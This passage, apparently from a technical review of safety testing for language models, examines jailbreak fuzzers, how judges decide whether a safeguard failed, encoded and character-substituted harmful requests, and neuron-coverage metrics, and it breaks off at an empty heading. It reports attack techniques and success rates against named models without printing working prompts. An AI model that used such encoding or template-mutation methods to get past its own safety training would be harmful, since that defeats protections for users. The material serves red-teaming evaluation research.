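Many of these rates are for models that developers have since withdrawn: Bard, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 (tested with GPTFuzzer's templates), Gemini 1.0 (LLM-Fuzzer), Gemini 1.5 (JBFuzz) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (TriageFuzz). The newest models named in any of the papers, such as Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Llama 2 is still available to download, so other researchers can repeat the tests on it. JBFuzz succeeded on 91 per cent of requests on Llama 2 7B and on all of them on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A rate from one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to the next,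 which may be more or less resistant.

### Wording rather than encoding

None of these seven fuzzers was built to search over encodings. Six vary the wording of a request or of the text around it, and TemplateFuzz varies the formatting of the conversation. Yu and colleagues say one limitation of GPTFuzzer is that it does not transform the questions, so a filter could still catch a prompt by matching keywords that an encoding would usually hide.

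The fuzzers' designs make unusual text less likely. Yu and colleagues rejected the random byte-level mutations of software fuzzers because these turn sentences into nonsense, and instead had a language model rewrite the templates in ordinary prose. PAPILLON is designed to produce fluent prompts because some defences block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, as it would to many encodings.

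The success rates are therefore weak evidence about encoded requests, where the outcome also depends on whether the model can decode the text. Models can nearly always read ordinary prose, so these fuzzers in effect test only whether a model refuses readable requests. Huang did vary the encoding, using string compositions, but chose them at random instead of learning from earlier results.

### Past success in place of coverage

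GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer are explicitly modeled on AFL, but neither uses the coverage feedback that made AFL efficient. Yu and colleagues state that LLM-Fuzzer has no guidance from code coverage or crashes. None of the other five fuzzers measures coverage either. Gohil lists a reliable, automated way to evaluate coverage among the conditions under which fuzzing works well, but uses a judge of harmful replies to meet that condition. Such a judge detects whether an attempt succeeded, but doesn't measure whether it exercised anything new in the model.

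Fuzzers for other neural networks do use coverage. *FuzzInsight* (2026) describes a fuzzing loop for image models that keeps a mutated image only if it increases coverage, however coverage is defined for that network.

GPTFuzzer keeps a template only if it has already succeeded, whereas AFL can build on inputs that have not yet caused a crash. When GPTFuzzer works on a single request that the model always refuses, every seed has an average reward of zero. UCB then selects the least-tried seed each time, in effect taking the seeds in turn.

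Trying each template on many requests eases the problem. A template that works on 12 of 100 requests earns a reward of 0.12, and one that works on 30 earns 0.30, so the fuzzer can rank them. But this takes 100 queries per template and doesn't help with requests on which nothing has worked. TriageFuzz gets a graded signal with fewer queries from its second model, which can score two refused prompts differently. Xu and colleagues, whose NeuronFuzz also uses a signal from before the reply, call the older approach response-level. An estimate of how close a prompt is to being answered still doesn't measure coverage, because it doesn't record which parts of the model's behaviour remain untested.

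Rewarding only success also does nothing to steer a fuzzer toward different kinds of failure. When Goel and colleagues used GPTFuzzer, its templates often succeeded on the same requests and left the harder ones unsolved. Each repeated success raises the seed's average reward and makes GPTFuzzer more likely to choose that seed again, whereas a coverage-guided software fuzzer gives no reward for repeating a path it has already covered.

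This design also makes a fuzzer unusually dependent on its oracle. In AFL, a mistaken crash report would add a false finding, but the coverage counters would still guide the search. In GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer, the judge's label both identifies findings and guides the search, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can misdirect it. If the judge labels a harmless reply harmful, the fuzzer wrongly rewards the template, adds it to the pool, and uses further queries on templates mutated from it.

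## How does a tester know that a safeguard has failed?

A tester has to judge from the text of a reply whether a safeguard has failed, which is a case of what software testers call the oracle problem. For an encoded request, the tester has to decide whether the model understood the request, whether it declined, and whether its answer would help with the harmful task. Many oracles check only one of these and then report only success or failure.

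### Rules that look for refusals

The cheapest way to detect a failed safeguard is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports that early jailbreak studies often counted any reply that did not open with such a phrase as a success. Researchers still use similar rules. The main measure in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is not an error or block message from the provider. This rule labelled about 215,000 replies at no cost, and the study also reports labels from a judge model.

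Such rules can recognise standard refusals well, but they count every other reply as a successful jailbreak. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model replied with a warning to parents, which contained no stock refusal phrase, so the rule recorded a jailbreak. A reply that misreads an encoded request also contains no refusal phrase, so a fuzzer that relied on such a rule would favour encodings that the model cannot read.

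### Classifiers and judge models

A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions. Mu compared one classifier and five judge-model methods on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for all five. The most accurate method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92 per cent of the first set and 95 per cent of the second. HarmBench's classifier agreed on 88 per cent of the first set.

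A judge can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms when few jailbreaks succeed. The second set held 330 replies, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85 per cent of the 330. Its other published scores imply that it flagged 85 replies as successful and was wrong about 30 of those. An oracle that labelled every reply an unsuccessful jailbreak would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

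The choice of judge model can matter more than the method. When Davis and colleagues kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate of one published attack ranged from 6 to 88 per cent. *MultiBreak* (2026) found a gap of roughly 30 per cent between two recent judges on each of two target models.

Davis and colleagues narrowed the range for that attack to 12 points by having a model see only the reply and reconstruct the request that it would answer. A second step checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than several similar decoys do. They designed the method to avoid false alarms, so it misses some real successes. It had the lowest error of the three judge-model methods tested in every category except incoherent replies.

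*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods on four open models and kept 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful (22 per cent, although the paper's text attaches this percentage to the harmless replies). On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier was one of the four, so Mu probably got a much better result for it because the replies were easier to judge. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

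False alarms accumulate over many attempts. This could happen in Huang's test of 20 transformations, and fuzzers make far more attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand, and its errors were independent, an attack making 500 queries per request would appear to succeed on 39 per cent of requests even if the model never gave harmful help. In one comparison in the 2026 audit, an attack that samples very many variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

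Other judges miss harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models label the same 900 replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of 900 replies from a different target as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78 per cent of the labels because most replies were clear refusals. When the smaller judges missed a harmful answer, they usually labelled it as evasion, especially if it was written as fiction or history. Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals this problem without human labelling.

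Testers can also check a judge with little effort by running it on replies to harmless requests, where any jailbreak it reports is a mistake. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this with a yes-or-no judge on harmless plain-text requests, and it labelled 61 to 70 per cent of the replies as jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it produced was within one percentage point of the share of replies that were not refusals. The judge was detecting the absence of a refusal, so they reported no attack success rates from it.

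### Human labels

Most of these error rates are measured against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. Bin Safi had two pairs of annotators each label a separate sample of about 40 replies, choosing among six labels. One pair agreed on 85 per cent of its sample and the other on 79 per cent. The annotators also found more compliance than the reference judge did. Their labels gave estimated compliance rates of 27 and 28 per cent for the two full sets, while the judge's labels on the same samples gave 17 and 15 per cent.

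Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harmful. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Under a stricter definition, fewer of the same replies would count as successful jailbreaks.

Time also limits human labeling. Bin Safi told annotators to expect 100 replies to take about 75 minutes. At that speed, one person would need about 131 hours to label 10,500 replies, so large studies use people mainly to check samples of a judge's labels.

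### What encoding adds

A model may encode its answer to an encoded request, and a judge that cannot decode the answer may mistake useful help for gibberish. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic had a language model decode such answers before grading them. Anthropic told the model not to correct mistakes, because a correction could make a useless answer usable.

Models also often repeat or restate an encoded request without answering it. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that read images as well as text, added a note to its grading instructions for this reason. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that their refusal judge counted these echoes as refusals, which makes a model look safer than it is. They recalculated their results without the echoes and withheld any that changed by more than the margin of error. A keyword rule would count the same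 echoes as jailbreaks.

Unusual characters can mislead the judge model as well as the target. Maddula cites earlier work in which added emoji made judge models less accurate at detecting harmful content.

Decoding has a right answer, so a tester can measure comprehension separately from refusal. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models, all now old, to decode texts and compared the output with the originals. Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71 per cent of harmless texts exactly but only 46 per cent of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues took the gap as a sign that safety training had stopped the model from decoding harmful text. But exact matching exaggerates the failures, because one wrong letter counts as much as a refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues made the same error before they noticed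 that their rule rejected nearly perfect decodings.

Bin Safi's results show how much a reported jailbreak rate can depend on whether misunderstanding has its own label. Of the first target's 900 replies, 100 were to encoded requests. The reference judge labelled 99 of these as something other than a refusal and none as compliance. The jailbreak rate would therefore be 99 per cent if every non-refusal counted and zero if only harmful help did. The number of non-refusals also varied from 49 to 100 across the eight judges, which Bin Safi attributes to the lack of a label for garbled decodings.

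### The Quad-State study

Maddula's study adds that label. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests, spread evenly over six kinds of harm. A program then put each request into seven surface forms: plain text, added emoji, look-alike characters, digits in place of letters, an encoded wrapper, invisible characters and a hybrid of several changes. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered all 2,100 prompts once, giving 10,500 replies.

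Each reply received one of four labels:

- **Harmful compliance:** the model understood the request and gave practical help.
- **Safe response:** it understood the request and gave no such help.
- **Comprehension failure:** it misread the request, for example by answering a different one.
- **Indeterminate:** the reply was empty or too garbled to classify.

A simple rule labelled empty replies and short refusals. A large judge model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, labelled the rest after reading the original request, the altered prompt and the reply. The judge needs the original request because a fluent answer to the wrong question looks normal on its own. For instance, when given an encoded request for help with a database attack, Mistral 7B replied that it had decoded the request and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A keyword rule would label that reply a jailbreak, and a judge that looked only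 for harm would label it safe.

The automated labels mostly matched the judgements of a second judge model and a human annotator. The second judge agreed on 133 of 145 replies (92 per cent). The human, who could not see the automated labels, agreed on 93 of 100 replies drawn at random. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.88 for the second judge and 0.85 for the human.

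Plain text and the encoded wrapper gave very different results, with 1,500 replies to each:

| Label | Plain text | Encoded wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 343 | 2 |
| Safe response | 1,153 | 494 |
| Comprehension failure | 4 | 984 |
| Indeterminate | 0 | 20 |

The share of harmful replies fell from 22.9 to 0.1 per cent, but the number of safe responses fell by more than half. A score that separated only harmful from harmless replies would show the first change and not the second.

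Because every form came from the same 300 requests, Maddula could follow each of the 343 harmful plain-text cases to the same model's reply to the encoded version. None stayed harmful. Only 34, or 10 per cent, became safe responses, while 299 became comprehension failures and 10 were indeterminate. A binary score would count all 343 as improvements in safety, although the model had apparently misunderstood the request in 299 of them. Replacing letters with digits produced the same pattern, as did the hybrid form. Added emoji and invisible characters caused almost no misunderstanding.

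The figure of 299 is probably too high. The human annotator checked 29 comprehension-failure labels on the three hardest forms, confirmed 19, and relabelled six as safe, two as harmful and two as indeterminate. If the 299 labels were wrong in the same proportions, about 196 would be misunderstandings, and the number of safe responses would rise from 34 to about 96. Misunderstanding would still explain more than half of the apparent gain, though 29 labels are too few for a precise correction.

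Mistral 7B also accounts for 273 of the 343 cases in the example, because it gave harmful help with 91 per cent of the plain-text requests. It misread 97 per cent of the encoded prompts, while Gemma 2 9B misread only 16 per cent of them and responded safely to 83 per cent.

Maddula also ran GPT-OSS 20B but left it out of the main results because its settings had changed partway through. The model returned nothing for the 300 encoded prompts, and a binary score would have counted every empty response as safe.

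The study has no harmless control prompts, so it cannot show whether the models struggled with altered text in general or reacted to the harmful content. Some of the responses rated safe may be blanket refusals, since the rubric counts a short refusal as safe even if the model did not understand the request. Three of the models were told to keep answers to 75 words, and many replies from two of them, including Mistral 7B, were cut off. All five models were small and compressed, which may have made them worse at decoding. Larger models can read more encodings, so the share of misunderstandings found here should not apply to them.

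### Why an earlier study reported high success

Sarabamoun (2025) found almost the opposite in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*. The study altered 10 harmful prompts in 15 ways and sent more than 2,800 variants to seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Encodings were the most successful group of alterations, and two common ones succeeded in 64 and 67 per cent of attempts.

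Both studies tested Mistral 7B, so different models cannot fully explain the different results. Sarabamoun reports a 90 per cent success rate for encodings on it, while Maddula found no harmful help in its 300 replies to the encoded wrapper. The two may have run different versions of the model, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a gap.

Different judging rules could explain the gap between Sarabamoun's and Maddula's results. Sarabamoun classified replies mainly by keywords and similar automatic checks, with manual review of ambiguous cases and no label for misunderstanding. If comprehension failures in Maddula's Mistral results are counted as successes alongside harmful compliance, the success rate becomes 97 per cent for the encoded wrapper and 93 per cent for digits in place of letters, which Sarabamoun also classes as an encoding. Both are close to Sarabamoun's 90 per cent.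 The match is only suggestive, since some misreadings may have contained phrases that a keyword rule would treat as refusals.

Sarabamoun also had no plain-text baseline. Mistral 7B helped with 91 per cent of Maddula's requests when they were in plain text, so even a correct figure of 90 per cent would not show that the encoding had weakened a safeguard.

The prompts could explain part of the difference. Sarabamoun's ten requests are a small sample and may have been easier to decode or less likely to trigger a refusal than Maddula's 300. Sarabamoun also allowed much longer answers and used a lower randomness setting. These differences might raise the number of real successes, but neither paper gives a way to estimate by how much.

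The judging rule is the most likely main cause of the gap, because identical replies to Bin Safi's 100 encoded requests produced a gap of the same size when scored under different rules. Applying the four labels to both sets of replies would test this directly, but Maddula has not released the raw replies.

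## What could count as coverage for a neural network?

Even a perfect oracle can label only the replies that a tester has collected. Coverage is meant to show what the tests have missed. Code coverage can't show this for a neural network, because every input runs nearly the same code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that most branches in the software depend on the size of the network's matrices. That size is the same for every input, so the branches rarely distinguish one input from another.

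Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each network, and most networks needed only one. What a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, its control flow does not represent that knowledge.

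Researchers have therefore defined coverage over the values that a network computes. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general definition. The tester divides the network into a set of units U, which may be single neurons or groups of them, scores each unit *u* by how it responds to the whole test suite T, and averages the scores:

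coverage(T) = (1 / |U|) × Σ score(u, T)

Under many criteria, a unit scores 1 if any test has reached it and 0 otherwise, so coverage is the share of units reached.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the simplest version. An input covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's activation above a threshold *t*, and neuron coverage is the share of all neurons N that at least one input covers:

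NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

(The paper's formula requires this of every input, but the text says "at least one".) At *t* = 0.75, the ten inputs that executed all the code covered 0.3 to 33 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network.

Suppose a toy language model has four neurons, A to D, in one layer. A tester sets the threshold at 0.5 and sends four inputs:

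| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, answered | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harmful request, refused | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrase of the harmful request, refused | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Meaningless string, not understood | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The harmless question covers A and the harmful request covers B and C, so these two inputs reach 75 per cent coverage. The paraphrase activates B and C again and adds no coverage, which seems right because the model treats both requests the same way. The meaningless string activates D and brings the total to 100 per cent, but the model replies that it doesn't understand, so no safeguard has failed.

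The test suite now has full neuron coverage but has found no jailbreaks. If the tester next sends an encoded request that the model almost answers, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage will discard it because it covers no new neurons.

Full coverage also leaves most combinations of neurons untested. Four neurons can be on or off in 16 combinations, and these inputs produced three of them. Pei and colleagues describe an image classifier that has one neuron for noses and another for red, and that might fail only on a clown. Photographs of a red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons without activating them together.

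On real networks, neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images covered nearly every neuron of a network that reads handwritten digits. Raising the threshold makes coverage harder to achieve, but the tester has to choose the threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran 10,000 test images through another small digit-reading network and measured neuron coverage of 100 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 24 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. They also observe that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron to some degree, so covering a neuron once may not be enough, and their tool records how many tests cover each neuron.

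### Finer divisions of each neuron

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with each neuron's normal range. They ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. K-multisection coverage divides that range into *k* equal sections and measures how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = sections reached / (k × |N|)

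Neuron boundary coverage instead looks at activations outside the range. Each neuron has one region above its highest training value and one below its lowest:

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |N|)

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and divides by |N|. Both measures give higher scores to inputs that differ from the training data, which could favour unusual encodings but also favours gibberish.

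Ma and colleagues also defined two criteria that need neither a threshold nor a range. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input:

TKNC(T) = neurons that reach the top k of their layer / |N|

A top-k neuron pattern records the *k* most active neurons in each layer for a given input, and the score is the number of different patterns that the tests produce. In large networks almost every input can have its own pattern, which makes the score little more than a count of the tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 images through two large image classifiers and found 4,999 patterns in each, even with *k* set to 1.

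### Distance and spread

Odena and Goodfellow faced the same problem when they built TensorFuzz, a coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks. If every new set of activations counted as new coverage, nearly every input would qualify and the fuzzer would have no guidance. Their rule treats the activations for an input as a point in space and compares it with the points already stored. An input *x* with activations a(x) counts as new coverage if its nearest stored neighbour is farther away than a chosen distance L:

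min ‖a(x) − v‖ > L, over all stored points v

The fuzzer then adds the input to its pool, as AFL does with an input that reaches new code. TensorFuzz uses an approximate search for the nearest neighbour to save time. Choosing which activations to include takes trial and error, and Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from just the network's final scores or the layer before them.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely activations spread and how they vary together, without dividing them into sections. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is large when their activations rise and fall together or in opposition. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with *m* neurons, the formula given in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review,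 is

NLC(layer) = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. This score has no maximum, so it cannot show what share of the work is done.

The toy model gives the following scores if every neuron's training range runs from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | First two inputs | With the paraphrase | With the meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
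| K-multisection coverage, k = 4 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Top-k neuron patterns, k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TensorFuzz, points stored with L = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| NLC | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.089 |

The meaningless string raises every score, although the model did nothing wrong, because all the metrics count unfamiliar activity and none counts failures. The results also depend on the settings. With *k* set to 2, the first two inputs would already give full top-k neuron coverage, and the string would add no new pattern because A and D are the two most active neurons for both the string and the harmless question.

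NLC is the only score that the paraphrase lowers. Adding a test can reduce the variance of a set of activations if the test's own activations are close to the average, whereas it can never reduce code coverage. Ren and colleagues describe a variant, NLC+, that ignores any input that would lower the score, so its result depends on the order in which the tester adds the inputs.

Sun and colleagues instead tried to cover the influence of one neuron on another. They adapted a criterion that NASA developed for safety-critical software, which requires tests to show that each condition can independently change a decision. In the network version, a pair of inputs must change the sign of one neuron and of a chosen neuron in the next layer, while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer keeps its sign. This is much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. The computation also grows with the square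 of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons, so Ren and colleagues left the criterion out of their tests on language models.

### The choices a transformer forces

Most of these criteria were designed for image classifiers, which take a whole image and give one answer. Language models are usually transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets a token draw on information from other tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. A neuron therefore has a separate activation for each token, and a tester has to make several choices to get a number to compare with a threshold.

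Coverage depends partly on where it is measured. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, recorded attention and MLP layers separately. With the same 1,500 ordinary questions and the same threshold, neuron coverage of Llama 2 7B was 51 per cent in the attention layers and 77 per cent in the MLP layers. Activations also tend to be larger in later blocks, so a single threshold is stricter for the early ones. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of both kinds of layer and some intermediate values as neurons, but excluded the values that a model uses only to calculate attention.

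The tester also has to choose which token to measure. Zhou and colleagues mainly used the last token of the request, because in these models each token has access only to the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole request. But that measurement comes before the model has written anything, and a harmful answer may open with innocuous words. Measuring later tokens would capture more of the answer, but the model would have to generate them first.

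Ren and colleagues instead averaged each neuron's activation over all the input tokens. Averaging gives one stable number for a text of any length, but it can hide a strong response to a single token. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on the other 19, its average is 0.14, well below a threshold of 0.5. Taking the maximum would preserve the response, but longer texts would then have more chances to cross the threshold. Encoded requests often take more tokens than the same requests in plain text, so their coverage could differ simply because they are longer.

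The same threshold does not work for every model. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.1 for OPT 125M, 0.25 for Llama 2 7B, 0.75 for Pythia 12B and 50 for Gemma 2 27B, because typical activations differ so much. NLC needs no threshold, but its scores also vary widely between models. On the 1,500 questions, its score for the attention layers was about 2,400 on OPT and 89 billion on Gemma. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared changes in coverage on each model instead of the raw values.

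Even figures for the same model can be hard to compare. For Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues found coverage of 51 and 77 per cent in the two kinds of layer, while Ren and colleagues report 97 per cent. Ren and colleagues used more test inputs and had trained the model further for particular tasks, so pooling is only one possible reason for the gap. For BERT, an older Google model, they report 100 per cent at the same threshold, so further tests could not add coverage.

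### Ranges that nobody can afford to measure

K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all require the range of each neuron's values over the training data. These ranges are quick to find for a digit classifier with 60,000 training images. For a large language model, finding them would mean running the model over its entire training set again, and Zhou and colleagues rejected all three criteria because this would take too long. They report that the internal values for 8,000 queries, equivalent to 0.0002 per cent of the training data, filled 5.2 terabytes. At that rate, the values for the full set would fill about 2.6 million terabytes.

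A tester could avoid the storage by keeping only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, but would still have to do the computation. An outside tester usually can't do it at all, because few developers publish their training data. Using a sample of the data would take less computation but change what the criteria measure. A neuron's range in a sample can't be wider than its range in the full data and will usually be narrower, so some ordinary inputs would count as extreme. Ren and colleagues calculated all three criteria on language models, but for classification they used models adapted to single tasks, with between 25,000 and 550,000 training examples each.

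The other criteria avoid this problem, though not all are easy to compute. NLC needs a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, which comes to 16.8 million values for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Neuron coverage only records whether each neuron has crossed the threshold, so it is one of the few criteria that are easy to run on a large model, but it is also one of the least informative.

### Coverage seen from outside

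All the criteria above require access to the model's internal values. A tester using a public interface doesn't have that access, but can define coverage over the prompts and replies instead. Earlier work on automated red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, often measured variety by how few words the prompts shared or how far apart they were in a numerical representation of their meaning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts can score well on such measures while all using the same approach to request the same kind of harm.

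They use a grid instead. Its columns are 14 categories of risk, such as privacy violations or financial and medical advice, and its rows are 11 styles of attack, such as slang or role play. This gives 154 cells. The idea comes from quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. The program keeps an archive with a place for each cell. It assigns every new prompt to a cell and stores it if the cell is empty or if the prompt scores higher than the one already there. Two numbers then describe the archive:

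Coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-Score = sum of the scores of the stored prompts

A prompt's score is the probability that a judge model assigns to the label "unsafe" for the target's reply, so the QD-Score can be at most 154. Coverage and the QD-Score are both necessary because coverage measures only the variety of the prompts, and a prompt can fill a cell without succeeding. For example, two archives that each fill 77 cells both have 50 per cent coverage, but if the stored prompts score 0.9 on average in one and 0.1 in the other, their QD-Scores are 69.3 and 7.7.

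The meaningless string would not fill any cell in a grid like this, provided the judges recognise that it doesn't request any kind of harm. The grid is also easier to act on, because developers can see from an empty cell which combination of harm and style to try next, whereas an uncovered neuron usually has no known meaning. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by defining internal coverage over concepts that people can recognise.

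But the grid depends on judge models even more than an attack success rate does. Llama Guard 3 scores each reply and assigns its risk category, and a general-purpose model assigns the style. If the category and the style were each right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, about one prompt in five would be in the wrong cell. A filled cell may also give false reassurance, because a single prompt fills it even if there are many other ways to make the same kind of request in the same style.

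People also choose the cells. Wang and colleagues took the risk categories from Llama Guard and ten of the styles from an earlier red-teaming project, then added plain requests as an eleventh style. If a kind of harm is missing from the list, it has no cell, so leaving it untested doesn't lower the coverage. Internal criteria use the network's own neurons, so a test can count as new even if nobody thought of the failure in advance. People still choose the layers, tokens and thresholds, but those choices don't depend on a list of known harms.

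Whether coverage reflects encoded requests depends almost entirely on the choice of cells. The 11 styles include misspellings and uncommon dialects but no ciphers or other reversible encodings, and the style judge has to pick one of the 11. A test suite could therefore fill the whole grid without containing any encoded requests. If each of Huang's 20 string transformations had its own row, the grid would grow from 154 cells to 434. The coverage of an archive that had filled every original cell would then fall from 100 to 35 per cent, with no change in the tests or the model.

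## Does higher neuron coverage reveal more failures?

In ordinary software, fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pairing. They found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because larger test suites tend to both cover more code and find more bugs. Böhme and colleagues report that Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a weak correlation after controlling for suite size, though later researchers criticised their method.

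Coverage is less reliable for choosing between fuzzers. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the rank correlation was only 0.49. Among pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10 to 15 per cent of programs.

This may be partly because bugs are rare, which makes bug counts noisy. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the benchmark programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. On the data from the 2022 study, the coverage ranking from one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than the first half's bug ranking did. On a second benchmark, the two predicted it equally well.

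Code coverage is logically linked to bugs because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs. This reasoning doesn't apply to neuron coverage, because a network can fail when neurons that earlier tests have already covered activate in a new combination.

### Early doubts

Researchers soon noticed that a test set can reach full neuron coverage and still miss many failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random inputs can cover nearly every neuron. It also reports that, on one small digit-reading network with the threshold at 0, two inputs were enough for 100 per cent coverage. The search found many more failures after that, but coverage could not rise any further.

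Sun and colleagues observed that a few inputs could give high neuron coverage even when the network handled them correctly. Their own stricter criterion, which tests the influence of one neuron on another, did not predict the number of failures either. They generated tests for ten digit-reading networks and covered more than 99 per cent of the neuron pairs in five of them. Across those five networks, the share of tests that exposed an error ranged from 7 to 19 per cent.

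### Adding jailbreaks to a test suite

These early results came from small image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues ran a more relevant test by adding known jailbreaks to a suite of ordinary requests and measuring how much coverage grew. They used OPT 125M, Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B. OPT and Pythia have no safety training.

Zhou and colleagues started with a base suite of 1,500 everyday questions and instructions. They then added one of three groups: 500 paraphrases of requests already in the suite, 500 plain harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks that put harmful requests into attack templates. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that these led to similar answers. They argued that under a useful criterion, coverage should grow little with paraphrases, which test nothing new, and a lot with jailbreaks. The criterion should also behave consistently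 across models, they said.

They also built suites that stayed at 1,500 requests by replacing 500 of the everyday requests with one of the three groups. The table gives the change in coverage relative to the base suite, averaged over the four models. All figures are for attention layers at the last token of the request.

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Plain harmful requests added | Jailbreaks added | Plain harmful requests swapped in | Jailbreaks swapped in |
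|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +6.2% | +15.2% | −0.1% | +10.7% |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 10 | +7.5% | +11.3% | +17.4% | −1.0% | +5.6% |
| Top-k neuron patterns, k = 1 | +33.0% | +24.6% | +33.0% | −8.6% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | +24.1% | +23.3% | +45.9% | −6.6% | +15.9% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +1.7% | +44.0% | −0.4% | +41.0% |

Neuron coverage came closest to the pattern Zhou and colleagues wanted, growing by 3.16 per cent with paraphrases and 15.23 per cent with jailbreaks. The results were similar on all four models. They judged neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage the most effective of the five criteria.

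The number of top-k neuron patterns grew by about 33 per cent in both cases, matching the growth of the suite, because almost every request produced its own pattern. On average, NLC grew most of all with swapped-in jailbreaks, but the increase varied widely between models. When Zhou and colleagues added the jailbreaks to the full suite, NLC rose by 109 per cent on OPT and by 5 per cent on Llama 2.

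The result also depends on which part of the network the tester measures. In the MLP layers, neuron coverage grew by 3.0 per cent with jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.4 per cent with plain harmful requests.

### Harmful content or unusual style?

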